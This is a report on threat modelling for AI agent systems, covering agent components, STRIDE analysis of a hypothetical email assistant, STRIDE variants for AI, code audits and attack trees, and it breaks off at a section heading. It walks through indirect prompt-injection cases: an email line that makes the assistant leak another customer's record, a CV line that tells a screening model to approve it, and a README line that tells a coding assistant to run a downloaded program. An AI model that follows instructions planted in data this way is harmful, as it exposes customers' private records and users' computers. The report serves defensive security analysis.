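# Threat modelling for AI agent systems: locating risks by component or listing them by category

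## The parts of an agent system and the purpose of a threat model

An AI agent system is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools, keep memory and act on other systems. A chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent system can send an email, change a file or run a command itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) asked the public for advice on securing agent systems because their actions affect real systems and attackers may be able to hijack them.

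Threat modelling means working out what could go wrong with a system and deciding what to do about it, ideally before the system is finished. In *What is threat modeling?*, the Threat Modeling Manifesto defines it as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". An analyst can list an agent system's risks by kind, such as prompt injection and data leakage, or draw the system's parts and work out what each part accepts without checking and what it can reject. The two approaches can lead to different decisions about where to put a safeguard.

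### The components

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) surveys open-source agents that run on a user's own machine and identifies their shared architecture. It uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent, which "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and follows a request to write next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet through that loop.

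The request arrives through a message channel, such as a chat app, an email account or a timer that wakes the agent on schedule. Software at the channel controls who may talk to the agent. The request then passes to the orchestrator, the program that assembles the model's input, reads its output and runs the loop of steps. Other authors call it the host, the runtime or the harness. For the weather request, the orchestrator collects the session history, descriptions of the available tools and any memory that seems relevant, such as the user's location.

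All of this goes into the context window, which is all the text the model receives for one step. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) represents it as x = S ‖ M ‖ T, where S is the standing instructions the developer writes, M is records from memory, T is the output of tools, and the bars mean that the orchestrator joins the pieces end to end. An attacker may be able to write some of M. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested put trusted and untrusted text into the same context.

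The model reads the context window and returns text, which may include a tool call (the name of a tool and its arguments). The model does not execute the call itself. The orchestrator extracts the call and passes it to the tool gateway, the component that carries out or refuses tool calls. The result goes back into the context window, and the orchestrator calls the model again until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches its step limit. The weather request needs at least two tool calls, one to fetch the forecast and one to write the file.

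In practice, the tool gateway is often more a role than a separate program. In many of the agents that Pirch and colleagues describe, the model interface, tool execution, memory management and file access all run with the same privileges, and some security rules exist only in the model's instructions, where later text in the context can override them.

The gateway needs credentials (keys, passwords and tokens) to prove that it may act on other systems, for example by reading a mailbox or querying a database. Memory is the text the system keeps between sessions. *MemLineage* (2026), a design for protecting memory, describes a store to which both the user's software and the agent can add entries. Its retrieval step picks a few entries and inserts them into the next prompt, so a sentence stored in March can reappear in a prompt in June. Pirch and colleagues single out the step where an agent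 condenses a long context into memory, because malicious text can survive the condensing and shape later behaviour.

Some systems add a sandbox, a restricted environment that gives a tool, or the whole agent, a limited view of files and network. A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. The one in the agent IronClaw exposes only a workspace folder and a list of permitted addresses to tools the agent calls directly, but it does not cover tools the agent reaches through an outside server. Other systems add a human approver, who must agree before certain actions go ahead. Pirch and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which users grant overly broad access, a habit that malicious add-ons can exploit.

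Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). The protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes servers, which offer tools or data, and a host application, which holds the conversation and creates one client for each server it connects to. Servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host is responsible for enforcing security policy and obtaining consent, so it covers the orchestrator and much of the tool gateway described above.

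The Model Context Protocol specification acknowledges that the protocol cannot make a host do that job. It requires hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool and advises them to treat a tool's description of its own behaviour as untrusted unless the server is trusted, but compliance depends on whoever writes the host. Since the July 2026 version, requests over the web carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can authorise a call without reading the message body. The protocol's maintainers count close to half a billion downloads a month of the main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so host developers' choices affect a great many systems.

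### Threats, vulnerabilities, controls and trust boundaries

Most definitions of *threat* in NIST's security glossary describe a circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system, for instance by unauthorised access, disclosure or modification. These definitions do not require an attacker, and for agent systems NIST explicitly includes the risk that a model takes harmful actions without one.

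NIST's *vulnerability* entry defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. The weakness may be in the software, the procedures or the safeguards themselves. A vulnerability class is a kind of weakness or attack, identified without specifying where in a system it occurs.

In this report, a control is any measure that prevents, limits or detects a harmful event. Lecture notes from Brooklyn College's *Information Security* define a control as an action or tool that removes or reduces a vulnerability, which is too narrow for agent systems because some of their weaknesses may be permanent. A control point is the component or flow where a control can detect an action and stop it.

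A component trusts an input when it acts on that input without checking it. A trust boundary is where data or commands pass between parts of the system that are trusted to different degrees. *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, an early attempt by the security consultant GTKlondike to map these boundaries, puts three around the model: one facing outside sources (users, websites, email bodies), one facing the functions the model can call, and one facing private data. The boundary with outside sources runs in both directions, because an outsider who can influence the model's input can also influence its output. GTKlondike also concludes that the data source has to enforce access rules for private data, because models do not.

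Later work also treats the model's output as untrusted. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before anything executes it. *AGATE* (2026), a proposed runtime defence, ignores a model's claims that an action is safe or that someone has approved it. The output should be treated as untrusted even if a company chose the model, paid for it and wrote its instructions.

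### What the label "prompt injection" leaves open

Prompt injection is text that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, defines it as developers combining their own instructions with untrusted content in one prompt, then treating the response as if a firm boundary had separated the two.

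SQL injection, the older attack in that title, also puts commands in a field meant for data, but developers can reliably prevent it. They can send the command and the data separately, and the database will never execute the data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning privileged components that a less privileged party can cause to misuse their privileges, and argues that developers can reduce the risk but may never remove it.

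In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the system and plants the text somewhere the system will read it. When this causes an agent to take harmful actions, NIST calls it agent hijacking.

"Prompt injection" names the kind of attack. A defender also needs to know where the text enters, which component wrongly trusts it, where the harm occurs, and where a control could stop it. Two cases show how much these can vary under the same label. David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it for interview. *SoK* describes a user who asks a coding assistant to set up a popular software project, whose README file contains a line telling the AI to download and run a program.

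| | CV screening | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of attack | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
| Where it enters | A document the applicant submits | A file in a public software project |
| Which component trusts wrongly | The software that accepts the model's score as a verdict | The orchestrator that lets the README steer the plan, and the shell tool that runs any command |
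| Where the harm occurs | The interview shortlist | The user's computer |
| Where a control could stop it | A recruiter's review before the score takes effect | A check between the model's output and the shell |

Only the top row is the same for both systems. A recruiter's review doesn't protect the coding assistant, and a check on shell commands doesn't protect the shortlist. The middle row can also have more than one answer. *SoK* attributes the coding assistant's failure to both trust in retrieved content and unchecked tool execution, which are faults in different components.

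In *PHANTOM-B*, a guide to threats in software that calls language models, the security consultant Adam Shostack (2026) advises readers to think of prompt injection as "a demonstration of the failure of controls". An injected sentence can do only what the surrounding system lets the model do, so a successful injection shows that a control was missing, but not which one.

The label "prompt injection" is still useful as a warning. David C lists developer awareness as the first step against the attack, since even experienced web developers misjudge it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners again ranked it first in the August 2026 risk list from OWASP, a non-profit security foundation. But Pirch and colleagues count it as one example of a broader set of problems, which includes malicious third-party add-ons and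 poor isolation between tools.

### The four questions

Threat modellers commonly organise their work around four questions, and Shostack (2024) explains their wording in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*. To answer "What are we working on?", teams need a shared picture of the system. They often use a data-flow diagram, which shows external entities, processes, data stores and the flows between them, but other drawings also work.

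Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" invites a team to reopen everything it has already finished. He acknowledges that some practitioners worry a narrow scope will miss threats that appear only when parts combine, but he replies that ever wider views yield a smaller share of findings anyone can act on. That is probably right for much ordinary software, but it fits agent systems less well, because a tool that reads web pages and a tool that sends messages may each look harmless to the team that owns it.

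Formal methods help answer "What can go wrong?" They include STRIDE (a checklist of six threat categories), attack trees and the public lists of attacks. The next question is "What are we going to do about it?" For each threat, the team can mitigate it, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. Dropping a feature can be enough to eliminate a threat. Shostack's example is a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents, which the company never uses again but must protect. The last question is whether the team did a good job, which the Threat Modeling Manifesto softens to "good enough" with beginners in mind.

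### An office email assistant

Shostack notes that ordinary data-flow diagrams can represent language models and MCP servers without new symbols. A diagram of a hypothetical assistant that answers a company's customer mail needs only nine elements.

Two of the system's nine parts are external entities: the outside sender, who can be anyone with an email account, and the employee who gives the assistant its tasks. Four are processes: the mail service, the orchestrator, the model and the tool gateway. The other three are data stores. Memory holds notes from earlier sessions, the customer database holds a record for each customer, and the credential store holds one key for the mail service and one that opens every record in the customer database. The assistant has no sandbox, and no human approver sees a message before it is sent.

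Thirteen flows connect these elements.

| Flow | From | To | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside sender | Mail service | Incoming email |
| 2 | Mail service | Orchestrator | The text of that email |
| 3 | Employee | Orchestrator | Tasks |
| 4 | Memory | Orchestrator | Saved notes |
| 5 | Orchestrator | Memory | New notes |
| 6 | Orchestrator | Model | The context window |
| 7 | Model | Orchestrator | Replies and proposed tool calls |
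| 8 | Orchestrator | Tool gateway | Tool calls to carry out |
| 9 | Credential store | Tool gateway | Keys |
| 10 | Customer database | Tool gateway | Customer records |
| 11 | Tool gateway | Orchestrator | Tool results |
| 12 | Tool gateway | Mail service | Outgoing email |
| 13 | Mail service | Outside sender | Delivered email |

The arrows show the main movement of data, so a lookup appears as a flow out of the database, without the query. The list also omits the screen where the employee reads results. The context window has no box because it is the content of flow 6.

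The system fails as follows.

1. An outside sender emails the company about a late delivery. Beneath the question is a line telling the assistant to find the record of a different customer and include it in the reply. The mail service accepts the message (flow 1).
2. An employee asks the assistant to answer the morning's mail (flow 3), and the orchestrator collects the message (flow 2).
3. The orchestrator fetches saved notes on how the company words its replies (flow 4). It joins them to its standing instructions, the employee's task and the email, and sends the whole text to the model (flow 6).
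4. The model returns a tool call that requests the other customer's record (flow 7).
5. The orchestrator passes the call to the tool gateway (flow 8). The gateway takes the database key (flow 9), reads the record (flow 10) and returns it (flow 11).
6. The orchestrator adds the record to the context window and calls the model again (flow 6). The model returns a second tool call, for an email to the outside sender with the record in its body (flow 7).
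7. The gateway receives this call (flow 8), takes the mail key (flow 9) and hands the message to the mail service (flow 12), which delivers it to the outside sender (flow 13).

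## Data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

The email assistant's nine elements and thirteen flows already form a data-flow diagram. STRIDE is a method for examining such a diagram piece by piece. If it works, an analyst should be able to find the leak of the customer record in the diagram before an outside sender does.

STRIDE stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. In *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) recommended that every Microsoft product team check its designs against these six categories. Their memo ran in an internal journal, and according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, the public could not read it for over a decade.

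### From six categories to a procedure

The memo defines each category and gives examples, but it gives no procedure for applying them to a design. At first, Microsoft's teams held large meetings to go through each piece of a diagram and ask what the spoofing threat was, or the tampering threat. The 2007 Microsoft blog post *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?* describes this as ad hoc. The process improved when the teams noticed that some categories make sense only for some types of element.

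Microsoft named the resulting routine STRIDE per element. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) divides it into four steps: draw the diagram, list the threats, choose mitigations and validate the result. Shostack, who ran the process at Microsoft at the time, aimed it at engineers with only a little security expertise.

*Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, gives rules for drawing data-flow diagrams. Every data store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads from it. Data moves only through a process, never directly from a person to a disk. Similar elements that use the same technology and sit inside the same trust boundary can become one element. In the paper's example, a system that collects sales figures, the first diagram showed a database with no reader because the customer had never mentioned one. The reader still belongs in the diagram,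 since anyone who can read the figures can leak them.

The analyst then marks the trust boundaries, which Hernan and colleagues consider perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram.

Finally, the analyst considers the threat categories that apply to each element, based on its type. The table below combines the Microsoft rules with the pairing of threats and security properties in *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007).

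| Category | Meaning | Property it violates | External entity | Process | Data store | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonating someone or something | Authentication | Yes | Yes | | |
| Tampering | Modifying data or code | Integrity | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repudiation | Denying having performed an action | Non-repudiation | Yes | Yes | Logs only | |
| Information disclosure | Exposing information to someone not authorised to see it | Confidentiality | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
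| Denial of service | Denying or degrading service to users | Availability | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining capabilities without authorisation | Authorisation | | Yes | | |

The blanks mark threats that don't apply to a type of element. A data store has no privileges to elevate. An external entity may be a person, and it makes little sense to speak of tampering with a person. Logs are the exception among data stores because repudiation does apply to them: an attacker who wants to deny an action may delete or flood the log.

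Still, the table only summarises experience. Shostack traces it to an unpublished analysis of security flaws, including those reported to Microsoft, and says it focuses on problems for which Microsoft issues updates. He does not claim that it applies universally, and suggests that other organisations might replace it.

In a variant called STRIDE per interaction, the analyst examines pairs of communicating elements instead of single ones. *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (2018) tested the two variants in a controlled experiment. According to *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), that experiment found no significant difference in precision or productivity, but did find one in recall, the share of real threats that the analysts found. The interaction variant also needs a larger lookup table, which Shostack considers too complex to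 use without a chart to hand.

The variant suits systems where most of the danger comes from a few interactions that cross a trust boundary. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) applies it to a robot controlled by a language model and examines six such interactions.

### The email assistant in 76 pairs

Two categories apply to each of the assistant's two external entities, six to each of its four processes, and three to each of its three data stores and thirteen flows:

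2 × 2 + 4 × 6 + 3 × 3 + 13 × 3 = 76

So an analyst has 76 pairs of element and category to examine, and just over half of them (39) concern flows.

None of the three data stores is a log, the usual defence against repudiation. After the leak, the company could not reconstruct which text led the assistant to send the email. Adding a log and one flow into it would raise the count to 83.

Placing the boundaries takes more judgement. A reasonable first diagram has the outside sender and the employee outside the system, with one boundary around the model and another around the customer database and the credential store. Seven flows then cross a boundary (1, 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 13) and six do not (2, 4, 5, 8, 11 and 12).

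*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare case study, assumes that flows inside a boundary are secure because the parts at both ends trust each other. For the email assistant, that assumption would remove the six inner flows from the analysis, including flow 2, which carries the attacker's line to the orchestrator, and flow 12, which carries the stolen record to the mail service.

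Hernan and colleagues are more cautious. They would still examine inner flows, in case the boundary is in the wrong place or the system changes, but with less effort. Giving inner flows less effort still suits the assistant badly, because an email does not become more trustworthy by passing through the company's mail service. Flow 2 therefore deserves about as much attention as flow 1.

If the analyst works through all 76 pairs, several of them catch the failure:

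| Element | Category | What the analyst can find |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Spoofing | The model can treat a line in an outsider's email as if the employee had asked for it |
| Flow 6 (the context window) | Tampering | An outsider can write part of the text on which the model acts |
| Model | Tampering | Text in an email can change which tool calls the model proposes |
| Tool gateway | Elevation of privilege | A request that began with an outsider runs with a key to every customer record |
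| Customer database | Information disclosure | A record can reach someone with no right to it |
| Flow 12 | Information disclosure | Nothing checks whether the recipient may see what the email contains |

An analyst can find the failure with this method, but only if they already know that language models follow instructions contained in data. The six categories don't include that knowledge, and Hernan and colleagues expect analysts to gain it by researching how the technologies in the diagram have failed before.

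### Tampering, spoofing or elevation of privilege

Analysts may disagree about which category the failure belongs in, and Microsoft's own definitions offer some support for each choice. Kohnfelder and Garg include in tampering causing a trusted entity to modify data improperly. Their examples of spoofing include forged email, although the sender in this case forges nothing and only uses the employee's authority. Under elevation of privilege, they list running untrusted data as code in a trusted process, which comes close to describing prompt injection.

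Hernan and colleagues advise readers not to "get too hung up over the terminology". In their example, an attacker deletes a name from a list of salespeople, so that person can no longer register sales. They call this tampering but accept that someone else might call it denial of service. Their advice is sensible if the only aim is to record the threat.

But the same article also recommends using the categories as a guide to the kind of mitigation a threat needs, so the choice of category matters. An analyst who files the leak under tampering will look for integrity controls such as signatures, and the malicious email will pass because nobody altered it on the way. Filing the leak under spoofing leads to authentication, which the sender can pass by using their real identity. Filing it under elevation of privilege leads to authorisation, which means checking whether the person behind the request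 may see the record. A gateway that checked this, and could trace the request to the outside sender's email, would refuse the lookup.

Kohnfelder and Garg warn about the underlying bug, in which a server carries out requests with its own rights instead of the client's, so a client can reach anything the server can. The assistant's tool gateway has this bug when it uses one database key for everyone's requests.

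The category a threat is filed under can influence the choice of defence, as *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* shows. In it, Nagaraja and Bahsi applied STRIDE per element to a medical assistant with five external entities, seven processes, four data stores and thirty-three flows. They filed prompt injection under tampering in two places, the flow from the user to the web application and the model itself. They proposed an input filter for the flow and further training for the model, and noted that these jobs often fall to separate teams that rarely coordinate. This is useful detail that a list with only the entry "prompt injection" would not have shown. However, both defences aim to stop the injection from succeeding, and neither limits what the model can reach if it does succeed.

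The same study shows that the choice of symbol also affects which categories apply. Nagaraja and Bahsi ran the model on their own infrastructure and drew it as a process, so all six categories applied. If they had rented it through an outside provider's interface, they would have drawn it as an external entity, with spoofing and repudiation as the main threats. Redrawing the email assistant's model this way cuts the count from 76 pairs to 72 and removes tampering and elevation of privilege from the model's row, even though the model would be just as easy to mislead.

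### Where the diagram strains

The single arrow for flow 6 carries the developer's standing instructions, the employee's task, the outsider's email, notes from memory and the results of tool calls, which deserve very different amounts of trust. An engineer who asks whether anyone can tamper with flow 6 may correctly answer no, because the connection runs inside the company's systems and nobody changes the text in transit. However, the text already contained the attacker's line when it entered the flow.

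An analyst can redraw flow 6 as five flows, one for each kind of content. This adds twelve pairs and makes the untrusted source visible, but it also shows a separation that does not exist in the running system, where the model receives everything as one text. Merging similar elements to save work does more damage. An analyst could easily combine flows 2, 3 and 4 into one arrow because they all carry text to the orchestrator, but a stranger's email and an employee's instruction would then look the same in the diagram.

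Shostack wrote in 2008 that data that has passed a check is trusted only for certain purposes, and he listed a way of recording those purposes as an open research problem. For example, an assistant should answer a customer's email but not follow instructions in it, and a standard data-flow diagram has no symbol for that distinction.

The model causes a different problem. Shostack's table of diagram elements defines a process as "code". Engineers can read ordinary code and work out, at least roughly, what it will do with a given input. They cannot do this for a language model, whose behaviour comes from training and can vary between runs on the same input. Microsoft's 2007 post says the threats to a given design are permanent, because a diagram has a fixed set of them. The assistant's 76 pairs do stay fixed, but an attack that failed last week may succeed if the company switches to a newer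 model.

The diagram also doesn't show the order of events. A programmer decides when ordinary software reads the database, but the assistant's lookups depend on how the model responds to whatever is in its context window, so an outsider's email can cause a lookup that no programmer wrote into the procedure. Each step of the leak is also something the assistant is supposed to do: read mail, look up customers and send replies. Hernan and colleagues admit they cannot show that individually safe components stay safe in combination. Attack trees, which trace an attacker's whole route to a goal, address this more directly.

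Kohnfelder and Garg discussed a situation much like the assistant's, but outside their six categories. They called it privilege misuse and gave the example of an administrator who browses an untrusted website or edits a document from an untrusted source. They thought software alone could not fully solve this, and wanted customers to set policies against doing either from a privileged account. An email assistant's job requires it to read documents from strangers all day while holding privileged keys.

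### Versions of STRIDE for AI

Some researchers have responded by changing the categories. Two methods are called STRIDE-AI. Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani published one of them in 2021, and *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) summarises it. The analyst lists the assets at each stage of a machine-learning system's life (data collection, training, deployment), describes how each can fail, and derives threats from the security properties that the failure would violate.

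The newer *STRIDE-AI* (2026) keeps the letters but redefines them for generative AI. Spoofing becomes impersonation of a model, tampering becomes poisoning of data or models, repudiation becomes loss of provenance, and information disclosure becomes model inversion, in which an attacker recovers training data by querying the model. The paper tests a chatbot that answers product questions and takes in customer emails, using fifty adversarial prompts of five types, each run three times because the model's output varies. One type is an instruction hidden in a retrieved document, which is how the email assistant fails.

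Some of the new meanings are narrower than the old ones, which is a drawback for agent systems. The email assistant leaks a record that the tool gateway has just fetched, not something the model memorised in training. An analyst who reads "information disclosure" as "model inversion" could miss this leak, which the old definition covers.

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a seventh category, A, for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, poisoned context, unsafe tool calls and subverted reasoning. This settles where to file the leak, but the new category isn't tied to a security property. Each original category is the violation of one, which is how an analyst gets from "elevation of privilege" to "check authorisation". An analyst who files the leak under A still has to work out whether the remedy is a filter, a permission check or a human approver.

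ASTRIDE is also a tool in which several image-reading models examine a diagram of the system and another language model combines their answers into one threat model. Bandara and colleagues describe the result as accurate, but they give little evidence for this. They trained the image-reading models on about 1,200 automatically generated diagrams. They report curves of training error, which they interpret as showing signs of overfitting (learning the training examples too closely), and show examples from before and after training. One model found only prompt injection in a diagram before training, and also found poisoned context and an unsafe tool call afterwards.

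These examples suggest that the training taught the models to name more kinds of threat. They do not show how many real threats the tool finds or how many false ones it reports. Bandara and colleagues set aside a sixth of the diagrams for testing but give no detection rate for them.

### Auditing source code from a diagram

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a stronger case for starting with a diagram. It uses STRIDE to decide which security bugs to look for in the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers, where it can use the shell, files, browser, stored credentials and messaging apps.

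Their diagram of OpenClaw has three main trust boundaries: where user input enters the agent's core, where the core hands work to tools and skills (installable add-ons), and where the agent contacts outside resources over the network. At each boundary, they asked what attacker-controlled data crosses, what privileged operation follows, and which component sits between the data and the operation. An auditor can use the last answer to find the code to inspect.

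They left out denial of service because it mostly shows up when software runs, and their tools only read code. They left out repudiation because they were not studying audit logs. They also split tampering into untrusted text entering the prompt and untrusted data steering a tool, because the code to inspect is different in each case. That left five categories.

| Category | STRIDE origin | Component that should check | Question it should settle |
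|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt handling | Tampering | Prompt builder, memory writer | Is this text safe to place among trusted instructions? |
| Tool and skill execution | Tampering | Tool dispatcher, skill loader | Is this argument safe to execute? |
| Permission and isolation | Elevation of privilege | Permission gate, sandbox | Does this action stay within its limits? |
| Network and communication | Information disclosure | Network client | Is this address, log line or error message safe to send out? |
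| Authentication and authorisation | Spoofing | Permission gate at the point of entry | May this caller use this function? |

The prompt builder is part of the orchestrator, and the tool dispatcher does part of the tool gateway's work.

To classify a bug, Zhang and colleagues go down their list of components and choose the first one where the missing check belongs. A user-supplied header that ends up in a log counts as a network and communication problem, because the fix belongs where the program writes the log. This rule is more useful than debating whether a bug is "really" tampering, because it identifies a component. It works best for bugs that someone has already fixed. Nobody has fixed the email assistant, and the rule would assign its leak to prompt handling, where a complete fix may not exist. The permission check that would have stopped the leak is further down the list, so the rule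 doesn't reach it.

Zhang and colleagues turned the categories into search rules for Semgrep and CodeQL, two programs that scan source code, and tested them on 446 published OpenClaw security advisories. They wrote the rules from 229 older advisories and collected the other 217 only after the rules were final. On the newer advisories, Semgrep's standard rules detected 21.7% and the extended set 66.8%. CodeQL's detection rate rose from 13.8% to 75.1%. These gains suggest that the categories capture recurring mistakes and not just quirks of the older bugs.

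The improvement was largest for bugs with a recognisable pattern in the code. In fifteen advisories, the flaw involved following a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location. Semgrep's standard rules caught none of these, and the extended set caught thirteen. The rules did much worse on incomplete lists of forbidden items, because code with a missing entry looks exactly like correct code.

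These detection rates are generous because an advisory counted as detected if a rule flagged anything in a file that the repair had changed, even the wrong line. When the researchers ran the extended rules on the whole current codebase, each program reported more than 3,400 findings. They checked 25 from each, and only 3 of each 25 matched the weakness the rule described. That is a precision of 12%, or about seven false alarms for every useful finding.

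The audit shows that an agent can have serious vulnerabilities that have little to do with whether its model obeys a malicious instruction. In one advisory, OpenClaw inserted the name of a working folder into its standing instructions. In another, it wrote a Telegram address into an error message. A permission check can also run after the action it should have prevented, however well the model behaves. The audit leaves out failures that depend on the model's judgement, so it complements tests of prompt injection but cannot replace them.

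### Tests of the method

STRIDE was in use well over a decade before anyone measured how well it works. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) observed 57 master's students in computer science over three years of a university course. The main results come from the first two years, when 41 students in ten teams analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers. Two of the researchers independently marked each team's report against Microsoft's catalogue of possible threats.

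On average, a team spent 25 hours on the work, found 21 valid threats, missed 39 and reported 5 that were wrong. So most of what the teams reported was correct, but they overlooked nearly two thirds of the valid threats. The best team found 53 threats and missed 2, while the weakest found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent more hours did not reliably find more valid threats.

The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and the researchers suspect that the students did not know how much they were missing. I think this is the more worrying result for anyone who relies on a finished threat model, because a reviewer can see and question a wrong entry but not a missing one.

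The 76 pairs also understate the work, because each pair can contain several concrete threats. By the same count, the students' diagrams averaged about 47 pairs, and the researchers identified an average of 214 applicable threats per diagram. At that ratio, the email assistant would have roughly 350 threats. Scandariato and colleagues estimate that one analyst would need up to 26 working days to cover their largest diagram exhaustively. That diagram had 26 elements, only four more than the assistant's when flows are included.

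With so many candidate threats, the order in which analysts examine them matters. *Finding security threats that matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant that puts risk first, in two industrial case studies. Participants found the same number of threats with either method in the time available, but they found twice as many high-priority threats with eSTRIDE.

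Researchers have also studied whether the diagram itself helps. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, point out that there is no agreed way to tell when a threat analysis is finished, so someone has to validate the threats afterwards, which slows the process. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied that validation step in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*. According to a summary by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, they found that written descriptions of the system and the threats are sometimes more useful than the diagram for judging whether an analysis is complete. This finding applies to checking a list of threats and leaves open how much a diagram helps people produce one.

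The case study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues is the closest test to the email assistant. It examines a small German company's system that reads customers' emails and attachments and produces market reports, partly using language models. The system's diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 flows and 2 external entities, which would make 166 pairs under STRIDE per element. To find suitable methods, the researchers narrowed 337 papers to 8, then chose three methods that use diagrams and were designed with generative AI in mind.

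- The AI-as-a-Service framework groups assets into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE-based threats for each group.
- ADMIn organises its attacks around datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI adds AI-specific assets, such as prompts, to the diagram and uses software to help identify threats.

They scored the results against OWASP's list of ten risks for language-model applications. All three methods found disclosure of sensitive information, poisoning of data or models, and attacks that exhaust the system's resources. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI found prompt injection at all four processes examined, but the AI-as-a-Service framework missed it. None found supply-chain threats or excessive agency, which means giving a system more power to act than it needs.

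Most of the email assistant's risk comes from excessive agency, because it has access to every customer record and sends mail without anyone's approval. If the company used a method that found the injection but missed this access, it would filter emails and leave the access unchanged.

However, blaming the diagrams for this would be a mistake, because the three methods come with their own catalogues of threats, which concentrate on attacks against data, models and inputs. The researchers also restricted their analysis to the AI-assisted processes and the flows directly attached to them, so they could have missed an excessive permission held by another component for that reason alone. They did not test plain STRIDE per element, which requires an analyst to consider elevation of privilege at every process, including a tool gateway.

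The study has other limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. It covers one system. The researchers decided which threats matched which OWASP risks, and they left out doubtful matches. Seven members of the company's development team rated the methods without having used them, after reading a report on the results. They preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only method with its own software, and asked for templates, short training sessions and a connection to their existing ticketing system.

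## Attack trees and the choice of defences

The STRIDE analysis of the email assistant produced a list of weak points, including a model that follows instructions in emails and a tool gateway with a key to every customer record. The list does not show how an attacker could use one weak point to reach the next. To find out, an analyst can draw an attack tree, which starts from the outcome the attacker wants and works backwards through the ways of reaching it.

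### Goals, alternatives and steps

Bruce Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) explains the method using a safe. The root of the tree is the attacker's goal, to open the safe. Below it are four ways to do so: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for it to be installed badly. Each of these can branch further, and the leaves at the ends are single actions.

An OR node succeeds if any of its children succeeds, and an AND node succeeds only if all of them do. Eavesdropping, for example, is an AND node, because the attacker has to listen to the owner's conversation and get the owner to say the combination aloud.

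The analyst can give each leaf a value, such as its cost to the attacker, and work upwards. An OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child, because the attacker can choose, and an AND node takes the sum of its children's costs. In Schneier's example of opening a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Paying that person more might raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, but the cost of the cheapest such attack would rise only to $60,000, because the attacker could use threats instead.

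By the same reasoning, Schneier thought that users of the email encryption program PGP worried too much about the length of their keys. An attacker who can record what someone types doesn't need to break the encryption.

A plain AND node does not record the order of its steps. Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues (2015), in *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction*, gave the first formal definition of trees with an ordered AND, written SAND, whose children must succeed in a fixed sequence. In their notation, a tree *t* is either a basic action *b* or a combination of smaller trees:

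t ::= b | OR(t, …, t) | AND(t, …, t) | SAND(t, …, t)

Their example is an attacker who wants full control of a file server:

OR(SAND(SAND(ftp, rsh), lobf), AND(ssh, rsa))

On the first branch, the attacker uploads a list of trusted computers through the file-transfer service (ftp), uses that trust to run commands remotely (rsh), and then exploits a bug in a local program to gain full privileges (lobf). These steps must happen in this order. On the second branch, the attacker exploits one bug in the login service (ssh) and another in its authentication library (rsa), in either order.

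Jhawar and colleagues define the meaning of a tree as the set of attacks it allows, so the file server's tree means exactly two attacks. Two trees that look different are equivalent if they allow the same set. *An Intuitionistic Linear Logical Semantics of SAND Attack Trees* (2018) lists one such equivalence:

SAND(A, OR(B, C)) ≈ OR(SAND(A, B), SAND(A, C))

If every branch starts with the same step, the analyst can write that step once, above the point where the branches divide. Under Jhawar and colleagues' definition, the analyst can do the same with a step that ends every branch. These steps are attractive places for a control because one control there affects several attacks.

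An attack–defence tree also includes controls. The analyst adds a defence node to each step that a control would make harder, then recalculates the values to see whether the attacker's goal has also become harder to reach.

### A tree for the email assistant

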